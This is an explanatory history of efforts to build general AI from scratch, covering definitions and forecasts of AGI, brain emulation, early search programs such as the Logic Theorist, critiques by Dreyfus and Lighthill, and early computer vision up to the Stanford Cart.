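# Why building artificial general intelligence from scratch has been hard, and whether it will stay hard

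## What building general intelligence from scratch means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of mental work a human can, including work nobody prepared it for. A chess program or a translation service does only one kind. From-scratch AGI, which some writers call de novo AGI, is AGI whose workings people design or train rather than copy from a particular person's brain. Researchers have pursued it since the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop, which most accounts treat as the start of the field of artificial intelligence. Most of the early dates predicted for success passed without it. People have blamed the delay on too few ideas, too little knowledge, slow computers, scarce data, and machines' lack of proper senses or a body. These explanations share an older underlying question of whether the hard part is getting signals from the world or working out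 what they mean.

### Definitions of AGI

Writers define AGI differently, and a forecast means little without its definition. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) estimates the chance of AGI from how long people have already been trying to build it. It defines AGI as computer programs that can do "virtually any cognitive task as well as any human", for no more money than a human would cost. The word "cognitive" excludes manual work. A footnote allows a collection of narrower systems working together instead of a single artificial mind.

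The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel of AI specialists and experienced forecasters a different definition of AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with professionals in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if professionals later improve.

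Neither test is stricter in every respect. A system that matched the best human at every desk job but cost three times the human's wage would pass the Institute's test and fail Davidson's. If it cost the same as a human but its maker kept it for internal use, it would pass Davidson's test and fail the Institute's.

Unlike the previous two tests, the definition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) requires machines to do physical work, such as mending a pipe. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding roles such as jury service in which being human is itself an advantage. The milestones in their survey include folding laundry, wiring a house and surgery. A program that can prove theorems and draft faultless contracts but can't do physical work would lack a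 large part of what this definition requires.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts as much as its content. In the same survey, from October 2023, the researchers asked about every task in one question and every occupation in another. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the answers should have been close. But respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ, but suggest that the framing of the questions may be responsible. The gap remained in the next round, which collected answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the dates from that round as 2042 and 2098.

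Other definitions are less demanding. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts about machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, required only that AGI outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Under a loose enough definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews in which 22.3% of 103 researchers held this view. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The sample is small, but those researchers' answer would make no sense under a definition that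 included physical work such as plumbing.

Researchers can measure how close a system comes to general intelligence, rather than only asking whether it has it. They often compare systems with each other or with people using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes as its standard the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits mental ability into ten parts, following a psychological theory of human intelligence, gives each part 10% of the total, and adapts human psychological tests to score AI systems. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 got 27%, and its successor GPT-5 got 57%. The worst weakness was in storing new long-term memories. Because the parts carry equal weight, a model cannot make up for that by knowing more facts. The scores don't show how long it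 will take to reach 100%, since the last 43 points may be much harder to gain than the 30 that separate the two models.

### Three routes, and where each is hard

Artificial general intelligence can be defined without specifying how to build it. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three routes. In from-scratch design, programmers devise algorithms (step-by-step procedures) that produce intelligence. In neuromorphic design, researchers study the human brain and borrow some key features of its architecture. In whole brain emulation, they scan a particular person's brain, translate the scan into a model and run the model on a computer, which should then think much as that person does.

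From-scratch design, neuromorphic design and emulation all need powerful computers. Eth thinks that sufficiently advanced hardware and AI research would be enough for from-scratch design. Neuromorphic design also requires neuroscience, mainly a conceptual understanding of how the brain works. Emulation needs less of this understanding, because a faithful copy should work whether or not anyone understands it, but it requires an enormous amount of detail about the brain.

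Eth argues that nobody is likely to get that detail without nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to record what happens inside brain cells and at the junctions between them. Besides passing along electrical spikes, neurons compute within their cell bodies and branches and exchange some 10 common chemical messengers and about 200 less common ones. The junctions also process information. A usable recording therefore has to capture detail smaller than a cell, across large circuits in a living brain. Electron microscopes have fine enough resolution but destroy the tissue, so they show structure but not activity. MRI scanners leave the brain intact, but their resolution is too coarse. Electrodes on single cells record only a few neurons at a time. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed in 2008 to do without new probes by running many automated microscopes in parallel on dead tissue, building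 models with the help of laboratory experiments on neurons, and refining the models until they fit. Eth doubts that this would capture enough detail.

Both plans depend on reading the brain, which is still the hard part of emulation. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), argues that getting the data to set each model neuron's parameters is a bigger obstacle than computing speed. The worm *C. elegans* is a good example. It has about 300 neurons, and a single chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Scientists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, yet the best recordings of its activity cover about half of its neurons, and only while the worm is held still. Schons calculates that a full record of a human brain's activity would take 17.2 trillion data points per second (86 billion neurons, each sampled 200 times). Current optical methods record about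 a million cells, 20 times a second.

As of 2026, scientists have basic models that span all the neurons of worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, but none has all the components that Schons considers necessary. For mice, they have models only of brain regions. A team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, but at 1/120 of natural speed and with wiring extrapolated from a coarse MRI scan. Schons's optimistic date for the first human brain emulation is the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years, and he expects it to emulate a generic brain rather than a particular person's.

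Some recent progress supports Sandberg and Bostrom's plan. The cost of tracing the wiring of dead tissue has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small organisms. The remaining step is to infer a brain's activity from its structure, an approach Schons calls speculative.

Researchers who design intelligence from scratch don't have to wait for any of these instruments. Their work is hard because they have no original to copy and must discover what processing produces intelligence.

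Neuromorphic design falls somewhere between from-scratch design and copying the brain. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* puts it much nearer to from-scratch design than one might expect. Its example is a cluster of about thirty neurons in the crustacean stomach. Biologists have mapped the connections but, after decades of work, still cannot fully explain how the cluster operates. Yet its function, producing a rhythm, is easy to state, and a programmer can reproduce it in one line of code. The essay argues that a brain circuit is useful because it exploits some regularity in the world, so people should be able to understand the useful part of its behaviour and write their own version, even if the biology is complicated.

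The argument is good but limited. The stomach circuit is easy to replace because everyone already knew what it was for, but most of the problem with replacing the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that does much of our learning and planning, is working out its function in enough detail to program it. The essay's author admits to a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that researchers already have a vague idea of the answer, and that many neuroscientists expect the study of the brain to take centuries.

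Large language models, the systems that some people now call AGI, are examples of the from-scratch route. They learn to predict text and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They contain networks whose units are named after nerve cells, but the resemblance is limited. Schons compares it to the resemblance between an aircraft and a bird, which both fly but by different means.

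### Writing the processing or training it

One of the two main ways to give a computer the processing it needs is to write a program, a list of instructions that the computer carries out exactly. In the older style of AI, the programmer had to know and state every rule. This works well for tax calculations but badly for recognising a cup in a photograph. A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness or colour of one point. A programmer might write a rule that identifies a cup by an ellipse on top of two vertical edges, but the rule fails if the cup lies on its side or a hand covers the rim.

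The alternative is to train an artificial neural network, which is a large calculation made of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer. At first the weights are random, and so are the answers. During training, a program shows the network an example, compares its answer with the right one, works out for each weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. After many examples, the network may recognise cups it has never seen. An ordinary program still runs the arithmetic, but nobody wrote a rule about cups, and it can be very hard to find one by looking at the weights. Schons puts the largest AI models of late 2025 at around a trillion parameters, most of them weights.

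With training, the designer no longer has to know the rules, but needs data (examples to learn from) and compute (the amount of calculation available), which are also scarce.

### From sensor to action

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup from a crowded table. It starts with signals from its sensors, which are a camera, pressure-sensitive pads in its fingertips, and gauges in its joints. A high-definition camera image contains about two million pixels, and none of them is labeled "cup".

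Perception is the processing that turns these signals into a usable description. The robot must work out which points belong to the cup and which to the jug behind it, how far away the cup is, where the handle points, and if possible whether there is coffee in it. The next step is decision, in which the robot chooses where to grip the cup, perhaps by the handle or the rim, and how to move its arm without hitting the jug. People know without thinking that a full cup must stay upright, but a robot has to learn this or be told. The last step is action, in which motors move the arm and close the fingers. The fingertip pads then send new signals. If the cup begins to slip, the robot has a fraction of a second to perceive it and tighten its grip, so perception, decision and action repeat until the task ends.

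When a robot drops a cup, the failure looks much the same from outside wherever in the loop it occurred. We can find out whether the sensors or the processing were at fault by having a person in another room control the robot using only its own signals. If she picks up the cup, the sensors and the hand were adequate and the robot lacked the processing. If she crushes it because she cannot feel her grip, a sensor is missing. However, she has handled cups all her life and fills gaps in the signals from memory. Her success shows that the signals are enough for someone who already understands cups, but not whether a machine could come to understand cups from those signals alone.

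### Five explanations of the difficulty

The explanations for the long delay imply different patterns of progress, so we can test them against history. If the field lacks ideas, faster machines and more examples should help little until somebody finds a better method. If it lacks compute, methods that failed on old computers should start to work on new ones with only modest changes.

Others have held that machines reason well enough but know too little, especially the common sense that people use without stating it. If so, a program should improve as its makers write more facts into it. A related view is that machines lack data, which predicts that a network will improve with more examples even if nobody writes down any facts. Still others hold that intelligence depends on senses or a body. If they are right, a system that learns only from text should stop improving at tasks that depend on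 how objects behave, and better hands, better touch or time spent acting in the world should help it improve again.

These explanations are hard to separate in practice. A faster computer lets researchers train a larger network on more data and try more ideas in a week, so one improvement can count as evidence for all three. Eth raised the possibility that with enough hardware people could "brute-force" an AGI they did not understand well, in which case more compute would have made up for missing ideas. Researchers also disagree. In the Cybernews survey that Playtech reports, 52.4% thought AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be.

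## The first forecasts and the growth of search, 1956 to 1974

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed the Dartmouth workshop, a two-month meeting of ten people, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves, and they expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these in a single summer.

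According to the proposal, the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of existing computers, though those computers might also be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. The proposal gives no date for a machine with general intelligence.

### The dated forecasts

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known early forecasts in a talk in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics found beautiful. He also said that most theories in psychology would by then be computer programs or statements about them. He expected machines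 to handle the whole range of problems that humans do "in a visible future", but gave no year. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov at chess until 1997 (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020), thirty years after Simon's deadline.

Muehlhauser (2016) read many old AI forecasts in their original context for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, and concluded that later writers often exaggerate them. One example is Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon says that people will keep the jobs in which they have the greatest comparative advantage, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level machines. But comparative advantage can leave people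 with jobs even if machines can do everything, so Simon may have meant his claim about capability literally.

Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, said in 1961 that machines might surpass humans in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". People often quote a 1970 *Life* magazine article in which Minsky supposedly promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, but he denied having said it. The article also contains errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and describing abilities that the Stanford robot Shakey didn't have, so the quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed.

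The mathematician I. J. Good gave more explicit dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until between about 1972 and 1989. Once such a machine could design a better one, he expected an "explosion" of progress. In 1962 he put this at 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that far surpasses any human intellect in 1994, give or take ten years.

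Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth proposers, gave no date for general intelligence. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances in problem-solving programs over the next ten or twenty years, but he thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In a 1961 panel discussion he said that computers were good at long numerical calculations but bad at pattern recognition, judgment and insight, and that those abilities might require a different type of computer.

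### How common the optimism was

Not everyone who worked with computers shared the optimism of Simon, Minsky and Good. Muehlhauser found that some of the earliest AI researchers, but not all, thought human-level machines might need only a couple of decades of work. Most early publications in the field give no estimate of how long it would take. A later collection of published forecasts includes only five that the earliest AI scientists made before 1971. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, so the surviving forecasts probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

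Optimists also failed to convince some well-informed listeners. At the 1961 panel, Minsky said that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory, though he doubted it. He was willing to bet that it could read print faster than a human. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

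In the first known survey of experts, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% 20 to 50 years, and 42% more than 50. The field had already had several disappointments by then, so we can't tell from these answers what the same people would have said in 1960.

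### How the Logic Theorist worked

The optimists could point to working programs. The most impressive was the Logic Theorist, which Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) describe in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*. It was designed to prove theorems in elementary logic from Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. A proof is a chain of statements, each of which is an axiom, a theorem already proved, or a statement that follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking a proof is easy, but finding one is difficult because the rules determine which steps are legal, not which are useful.

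The program usually worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, trying its methods in a set order:

1. **Substitution.** Look for a known theorem that becomes the target when other expressions replace its variables.
2. **Detachment.** To prove B, look for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", and make A the new problem.
3. **Chaining.** To prove "a implies c", look for a known theorem "a implies b", and make "b implies c" the new problem. The program could also start from the other end.

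Suppose that the target is "p implies p". Substitution fails because the program has no sufficiently similar theorem in memory. Detachment finds "p implies (p implies p)", so a proof of p would be enough, but p stands for any statement and has no proof. The program then tries chaining. It already has "p implies (p or p)" in memory, so it only needs "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom and completes the proof.

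To avoid trying every theorem in memory, the program counted features of each expression, such as its number of distinct variables, and tried substitution only in theorems whose counts matched the target's. This left about one theorem in ten.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*, about half of them in less than a minute each. Its performance depended on which theorems it had in memory. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with all the earlier theorems, failed with only the axioms, and succeeded in fifteen minutes with the axioms and one helpful earlier theorem. Newell and colleagues saw in this a resemblance to human students, who also do better with a hint. Their more important finding, as it turned out, was that proof times rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each additional step.

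They calculated that their main exhaustive method would need hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. The comparison was fair to that method, but better methods existed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) that the logician Hao Wang had soon written a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes by a fixed procedure, without rules of thumb. This part of logic has a mechanical solution, so success at it was weaker evidence about human thinking than it first appeared.

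### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, separated the method of solving problems from the subject matter. The chapter *Allen Newell* in *This Could Be Important* describes the program's main technique, means-ends analysis, as asking for the best way to reach a goal from the present position. The program found a difference between its present state and the goal, then picked an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If the operation didn't apply to the present state, the program set a subgoal of making it apply and worked on that subgoal in the same way.

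For example, suppose it has to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, so it applies a rule that swaps them and gets "(if not P, then Q) and R". The first half should contain "or" instead of "if", so it applies a rule that rewrites "if not P, then Q" as "P or Q". Now only P and Q are in the wrong order, and another swap finishes the task.

The same method solved the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, in which a small boat must carry everyone across a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. According to the National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*, the program set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade. But its generality was limited because, for each new subject, a person had to describe the possible situations, list the operations and specify which differences each operation reduced.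 In doing so, the person supplied much of the understanding of the problem before the program started.

Success on small problems looked like progress towards general intelligence because many researchers thought that intelligent activities differ mainly in complexity. Newell and colleagues expected a person to use similar programs for doing mathematics and choosing a chess move. They also argued that nothing beyond such a program was needed to explain a successful problem solver. Nobody before them had specified a mechanism that could solve such problems by selective search, so a working one was a discovery. Chess seemed especially promising. In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Feigenbaum and McCorduck recall that young researchers believed great chess playing contained the core of human intellectual behaviour.

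The programs handled longer problems badly, so extending them might not have been enough to solve difficult problems, even if those were just longer versions of easy ones.

### The combinatorial explosion

If a problem offers b choices at each step and takes d steps to solve, there are b^d possible sequences of choices. This rapid growth in possibilities as steps are added is called the combinatorial explosion. With 10 choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 sequences, and a computer that checks a million a second would need about 3 million years to go through them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time.

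In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, submitted for publication in October 1960, Minsky wrote that searching every path through checkers involves about 10^40 move choices, and through chess about 10^120. He wrote that the chess calculation would take impossibly long even if every particle in the galaxy were part of one parallel computer, so better hardware alone could not make this search practical.

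Researchers' main answer was the heuristic, a rule of thumb that leaves out choices unlikely to help. Newell and Simon (1976) later described intelligence in a system with limited resources as making wise choices of what to do next. A heuristic that keeps 3 of every 10 choices makes an enormous difference to a 20-step problem, but the explosion returns when the problem gets longer:

| Choices tried at each step | Steps | Sequences | Time at a million a second |
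|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10^10 | 2.8 hours |
| 10 | 20 | 10^20 | 3.2 million years |
| 3 | 20 | 3.5 × 10^9 | 58 minutes |
| 3 | 40 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 390,000 years |

Pruning can also discard the answer. If only one sequence works, and the heuristic has a 95% chance of keeping the right choice at each step, it will keep the whole sequence through 20 steps only about 36% of the time. A less strict heuristic discards the right choice less often but leaves more to search.

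Finding a correct halfway point helps even more. It splits a 20-step problem into two 10-step problems with 2 × 10^10 sequences in total, and searching them takes less than six hours instead of 3 million years. This is why one earlier theorem let the Logic Theorist prove Theorem 2.12. But somebody has to know which halfway point is useful, and in that experiment it was the people running the program.

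Heuristics transferred poorly between domains because each heuristic relies on facts about its own domain. Counting the variables in a formula helps to find a similar theorem, but it doesn't help to translate a Russian sentence. Herbert Gelernter's Geometry Theorem Machine of 1959 saved time by rejecting any subgoal that was false in a diagram of the problem. In a 1960 article, he claimed that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. The forecast was wrong, and number theory has no comparable diagram for checking subgoals.

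Even two games played on the same board could need different methods. Checkers has few kinds of move and forces players to capture, so Arthur Samuel's program could look as many as twenty moves ahead in places, and it beat a former Connecticut champion. Chess has too many possibilities to search that far ahead, so a chess program had to ignore most moves, and nobody had a reliable rule for which ones to ignore. Newell considered having the machine look occasionally, at random, for moves that sacrifice the queen. Dreyfus objected that a good player looks for such a sacrifice when the position warrants it.

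None of these programs had a sensor. People gave them a complete, unambiguous description of the chess position or theorem, and the programs still struggled. Working out what to do was therefore hard even when the machine didn't have to gather or interpret signals. This supports the explanation that the field lacked ideas. It also fits the view that programs lacked knowledge, since a good heuristic is largely knowledge about a domain.

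### Dreyfus and the comparison with alchemy

Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where Newell also worked. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate Newell and Simon's work. In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus began by arguing that AI had stagnated. In games, problem solving and translation, he saw quick success on simple tasks, then bold predictions, then little further progress. In 1960, Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. US government agencies had spent about $16 million over ten years on machine translation without getting good translations. Pattern recognition, which the other areas needed, had not even had an easy early success.

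He thought this was because people process information in ways that step-by-step programs leave out. One is "fringe consciousness", a background awareness of many things without examining each. He cites a chess player who, thinking aloud, notices an undefended rook before working through possible moves. By Newell, Shaw and Simon's own estimate, a human considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, so the player can't have found the rook by checking everything. Someone betting on a horse normally looks at its age, jockey and past results, but would also consider an allergy to goldenrod if they learned of one. A program would never finish checking every such fact, but if it excluded them all, it would sometimes miss one that matters.

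People can also tell the essential parts of a problem from the incidental ones. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a planning program for logic that first ignored minor changes to a formula. But they themselves had sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus argued that this sorting was the insight the program was supposed to explain. If another program did the sorting, it would need its own way of telling what was essential, and so on without end.

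The third human ability on Dreyfus's list is tolerating ambiguity. A word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings are also unsettled. People make each meaning only as precise as they need. He thought a digital computer would be unable to settle the meaning of any word until it had settled the meanings of all the others.

He concluded that digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal tasks such as checkers, but not everyday, open-ended activities such as understanding a language. Chess fell in between, and he expected computers to make only limited progress there. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early success in distilling mercury encouraged centuries of attempts to make gold by the wrong method. In the short run he recommended that people and computers work together, with a chess player choosing where to look and a machine calculating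 the variations. In the long run he thought AI would need non-digital machines.

AI researchers reacted angrily to Dreyfus's criticism. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968), a mathematician at MIT, accused him of getting his facts wrong and of treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could work. He added that a chess program had since beaten Dreyfus. Papert defended Simon against the charge of hiding difficulties by pointing out that Dreyfus had taken many of them from Simon and Newell's own papers. He also argued that the field looked stagnant because it was maturing, as specialists moved from building whole machines to solving technical problems.

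Papert's best objection to Dreyfus was that even if some tasks were beyond the computers of the time, one could still ask what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade.

Dreyfus was wrong about chess in the long run. Deep Blue, a digital computer, played by searching enormous numbers of positions and judging them with chess-specific rules. He was also wrong to rule out digital computers for language, since today's language models run on them. But his criticism of the programs of 1965 was good. Muehlhauser, who had expected to side with the AI researchers, judged the paper largely correct for roughly the right reasons. He notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the techniques of the time. On that reading, Dreyfus correctly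 identified tasks for which people would struggle to write explicit rules.

Dreyfus quoted Shannon's 1961 suggestion of a computer in which no single component has a simple, easily described function. Trained neural networks fit this description quite well. Neither man seems to have foreseen that an ordinary digital computer could run such a network as a program.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the main critic was James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics. The Science Research Council, which funded most university science, asked him to review AI to help it decide which projects to support. Lighthill described his 1973 survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. The Council published it with comments from other scientists.

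The *Lighthill report* divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as programs for industrial use. Category C was using computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was building robots, broadly defined, which Lighthill saw as a bridge between the other two. He judged category B a failure. He found attempts to build a robot that combined hand-eye coordination with common-sense problem solving entirely disappointing, and chess programs no better than human amateurs. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, which made general methods impractically slow outside small problems. The programs that did work depended on detailed heuristics for one particular problem. He expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, the study of the brain would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon category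 B.

In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy complained that Lighthill listed many authors but cited no specific papers. His main objection was that Lighthill's categories treated the study of problem solving only as a bridge between other subjects. AI researchers study how problem solving works, whether or not the result is useful or resembles a brain. McCarthy was correct that this was a science in its own right, but that didn't show that its methods would scale up.

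Lighthill's evidence on scaling was strong, but the problem was already known. Minsky had given the numbers thirteen years earlier, and Newell had admitted in 1962 that most problems of organising his programs were still unsolved to some extent. Lighthill's forecast was less accurate than his diagnosis. Researchers had not abandoned category B by 1998, and in 1997 a chess program had beaten the world champion by combining problem-specific heuristics with far more computing power. He was right that general search was not enough, but he underestimated what researchers could do by adding to it.

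### The first AI winter

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and confidence after AI fails to meet expectations. The first cuts came before Lighthill's report. In 1966 a US advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none soon would, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Funding for neural networks shrank after Minsky and Papert proved in a 1969 book that simple versions had serious limits. After Lighthill's report, the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. In the United States, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, reduced its AI funding around the same time. Congress had told it to fund work with a military mission instead of basic research, so the cuts alone don't show that officials had lost faith in AI.

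Historians disagree about how severe this winter was. Muehlhauser cites several who date its start to about 1973. He also cites Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher and historian, who calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and thinks the promise of useful applications kept total funding up. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, remembered "explosive growth". By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the methods behind the demonstrations didn't seem to work on larger problems.

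Expectations changed more clearly than funding did. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 McCarthy estimated that it would take five to 500 years. He said the work needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first.

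## Why seeing proved harder than reasoning, 1966 to 1990

A camera gave a computer plenty of signals, but nobody could write a program that reliably worked out what they showed. Many in the field had expected vision to be easier to program than logic or chess, because most people find seeing much easier than logic.

### The Summer Vision Project

In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) planned for MIT's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". His memo of 7 July split the work among about ten people. Their program would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the shape and surface of each region, and name the objects by comparing these descriptions with a list of known objects. For example, it might identify a cylinder from a smooth rounded face next to a face with two straight sides and two curved ones.

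In July the program was to handle plain balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, against a plain background. In August the group would move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette pack, and then to tools and cups.

*50 years of computer vision* (Turk, 2016) calls the often-told story that MIT naively gave undergraduates a summer to solve computer vision only partly true. Turk had heard Minsky tell a class that the group had a specific early goal and put an undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, in charge to bring in fresh eyes. Papert's memo partly supports this, since it promised only part of a visual system and set a modest goal for July. But a program that could name cups and tools by September would have been well ahead of what the laboratory had three years later.

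Little seems to have come directly from the project. Leslie Lamport, a member of the team, remarks in *Summer Vision Programs* that the document describing his programs is "of no technical interest". In *1968–1969 Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1969) called most past attempts to analyse scenes by computer "rather fruitless". By then their laboratory had programs that could recognise wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks, which is closer to the July list than to the August one.

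The laboratory already had a camera, which measured the brightness of each point through coloured filters. Minsky and Papert concentrated on single still pictures because people understand photographs well, even without other signals from the scene. They thought people do this by combining what they see with what they know about the world.

### From pixels to a cup

A cup is a good example of what the programs had to deal with. A dull surface looks brighter if more light reaches it, if it reflects more of that light, and if it faces the lamp. Roughly, the value of a pixel is the amount of light, times the fraction reflected, times the cosine of the angle by which the surface tilts away from the lamp. For a small patch on the side of a cup, this might give:

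| Patch | Light | Fraction reflected | Tilt | Pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cup facing the lamp | 100 | 0.8 | 0° | 80 |
| White cup turned away | 100 | 0.8 | 60° | 40 |
| White cup in partial shadow | 50 | 0.8 | 0° | 40 |
| Grey cup facing the lamp | 100 | 0.4 | 0° | 40 |

The same white cup can give a brightness value of 80 or 40, and a value of 40 can come from a tilted surface, a shadow or grey paint. A more precise camera would not help, because all three can produce exactly the same value. The program has one number and three unknowns, so it has to make assumptions about the scene. Minsky and Papert describe a program by their colleague Berthold Horn that recovered the shape of a sphere from its shading. It assumed that the sphere was the same colour all over and that the light came from a compact source.

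Shapes are ambiguous too. The rim of a cup looks like a circle from above, an ellipse from an angle and almost a straight line from the side. The handle disappears when it points away from the camera. A jug standing in front hides part of the cup's outline and replaces it with its own edge. A cup twice as large and twice as far away produces an image of the same size, and a good photograph of a cup can produce nearly the same image as the cup itself.

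A programmer who tried to store a picture of the cup for every situation would face another combinatorial explosion. Ten directions of light, 100 orientations, 10 distances and 100 ways for other objects to hide part of the cup make a million pictures of one cup.

Even much simpler scenes were difficult. Minsky and Papert report brightness measurements along a line across a picture of three dull white cubes against a dark background. The brightness changed at the edges of the cubes, but also at shadows, a spot of dirt and the reflection of one cube in another. Some real edges, where two faces of the same colour met, gave only a weak signal. A program that marked every sharp change would therefore find false edges and miss some real ones.

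Most early vision programs worked in stages, typically removing noise, strengthening features, extracting edges, grouping them into objects and naming the objects. Each stage passed its mistakes to the next. If each of five stages is right 90% of the time and none corrects an earlier error, the final answer is right only about 59% of the time. Minsky and Papert wanted information to flow in both directions, so that a guess about the object could help find its edges. One of their programs found some of the edges of a block, predicted where the others should be and checked only those places, which reduced the number of possible lines to check from thousands to tens.

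The guesses depended on the fact that blocks have straight and often parallel edges, which does not help in recognizing fruit. Vision programs needed knowledge about particular kinds of objects, just as search programs needed heuristics for particular kinds of problems.

Other sensors could remove some of the ambiguity. Minsky and Papert mention optical radar, which measures distances by sending out light. But a program given the distance to every point must still pick out the points that belong to the cup and identify it as a cup.

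### The Stanford Cart

The Stanford Cart carried a television camera for more than a decade before it could navigate a room on its own. Engineers at Stanford built it in the early 1960s to study how people on Earth could steer a vehicle on the Moon (Moravec, 1980, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*). During the 1970s, Moravec wrote a program to drive it using only the pictures from its camera.

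*The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes how the program steered the Cart. At each stop, the camera slid along a half-metre track and took nine pictures. The program picked about 30 distinctive spots in the middle picture, such as corners with strong contrast, and looked for them in the other eight. Nearby objects shift more from picture to picture than distant ones, so the program could calculate how far away each spot was. It then planned a path around the spots, drove the Cart about a metre and started again. It could not recognise any of the objects, and represented a chair only as a cluster of points to avoid.

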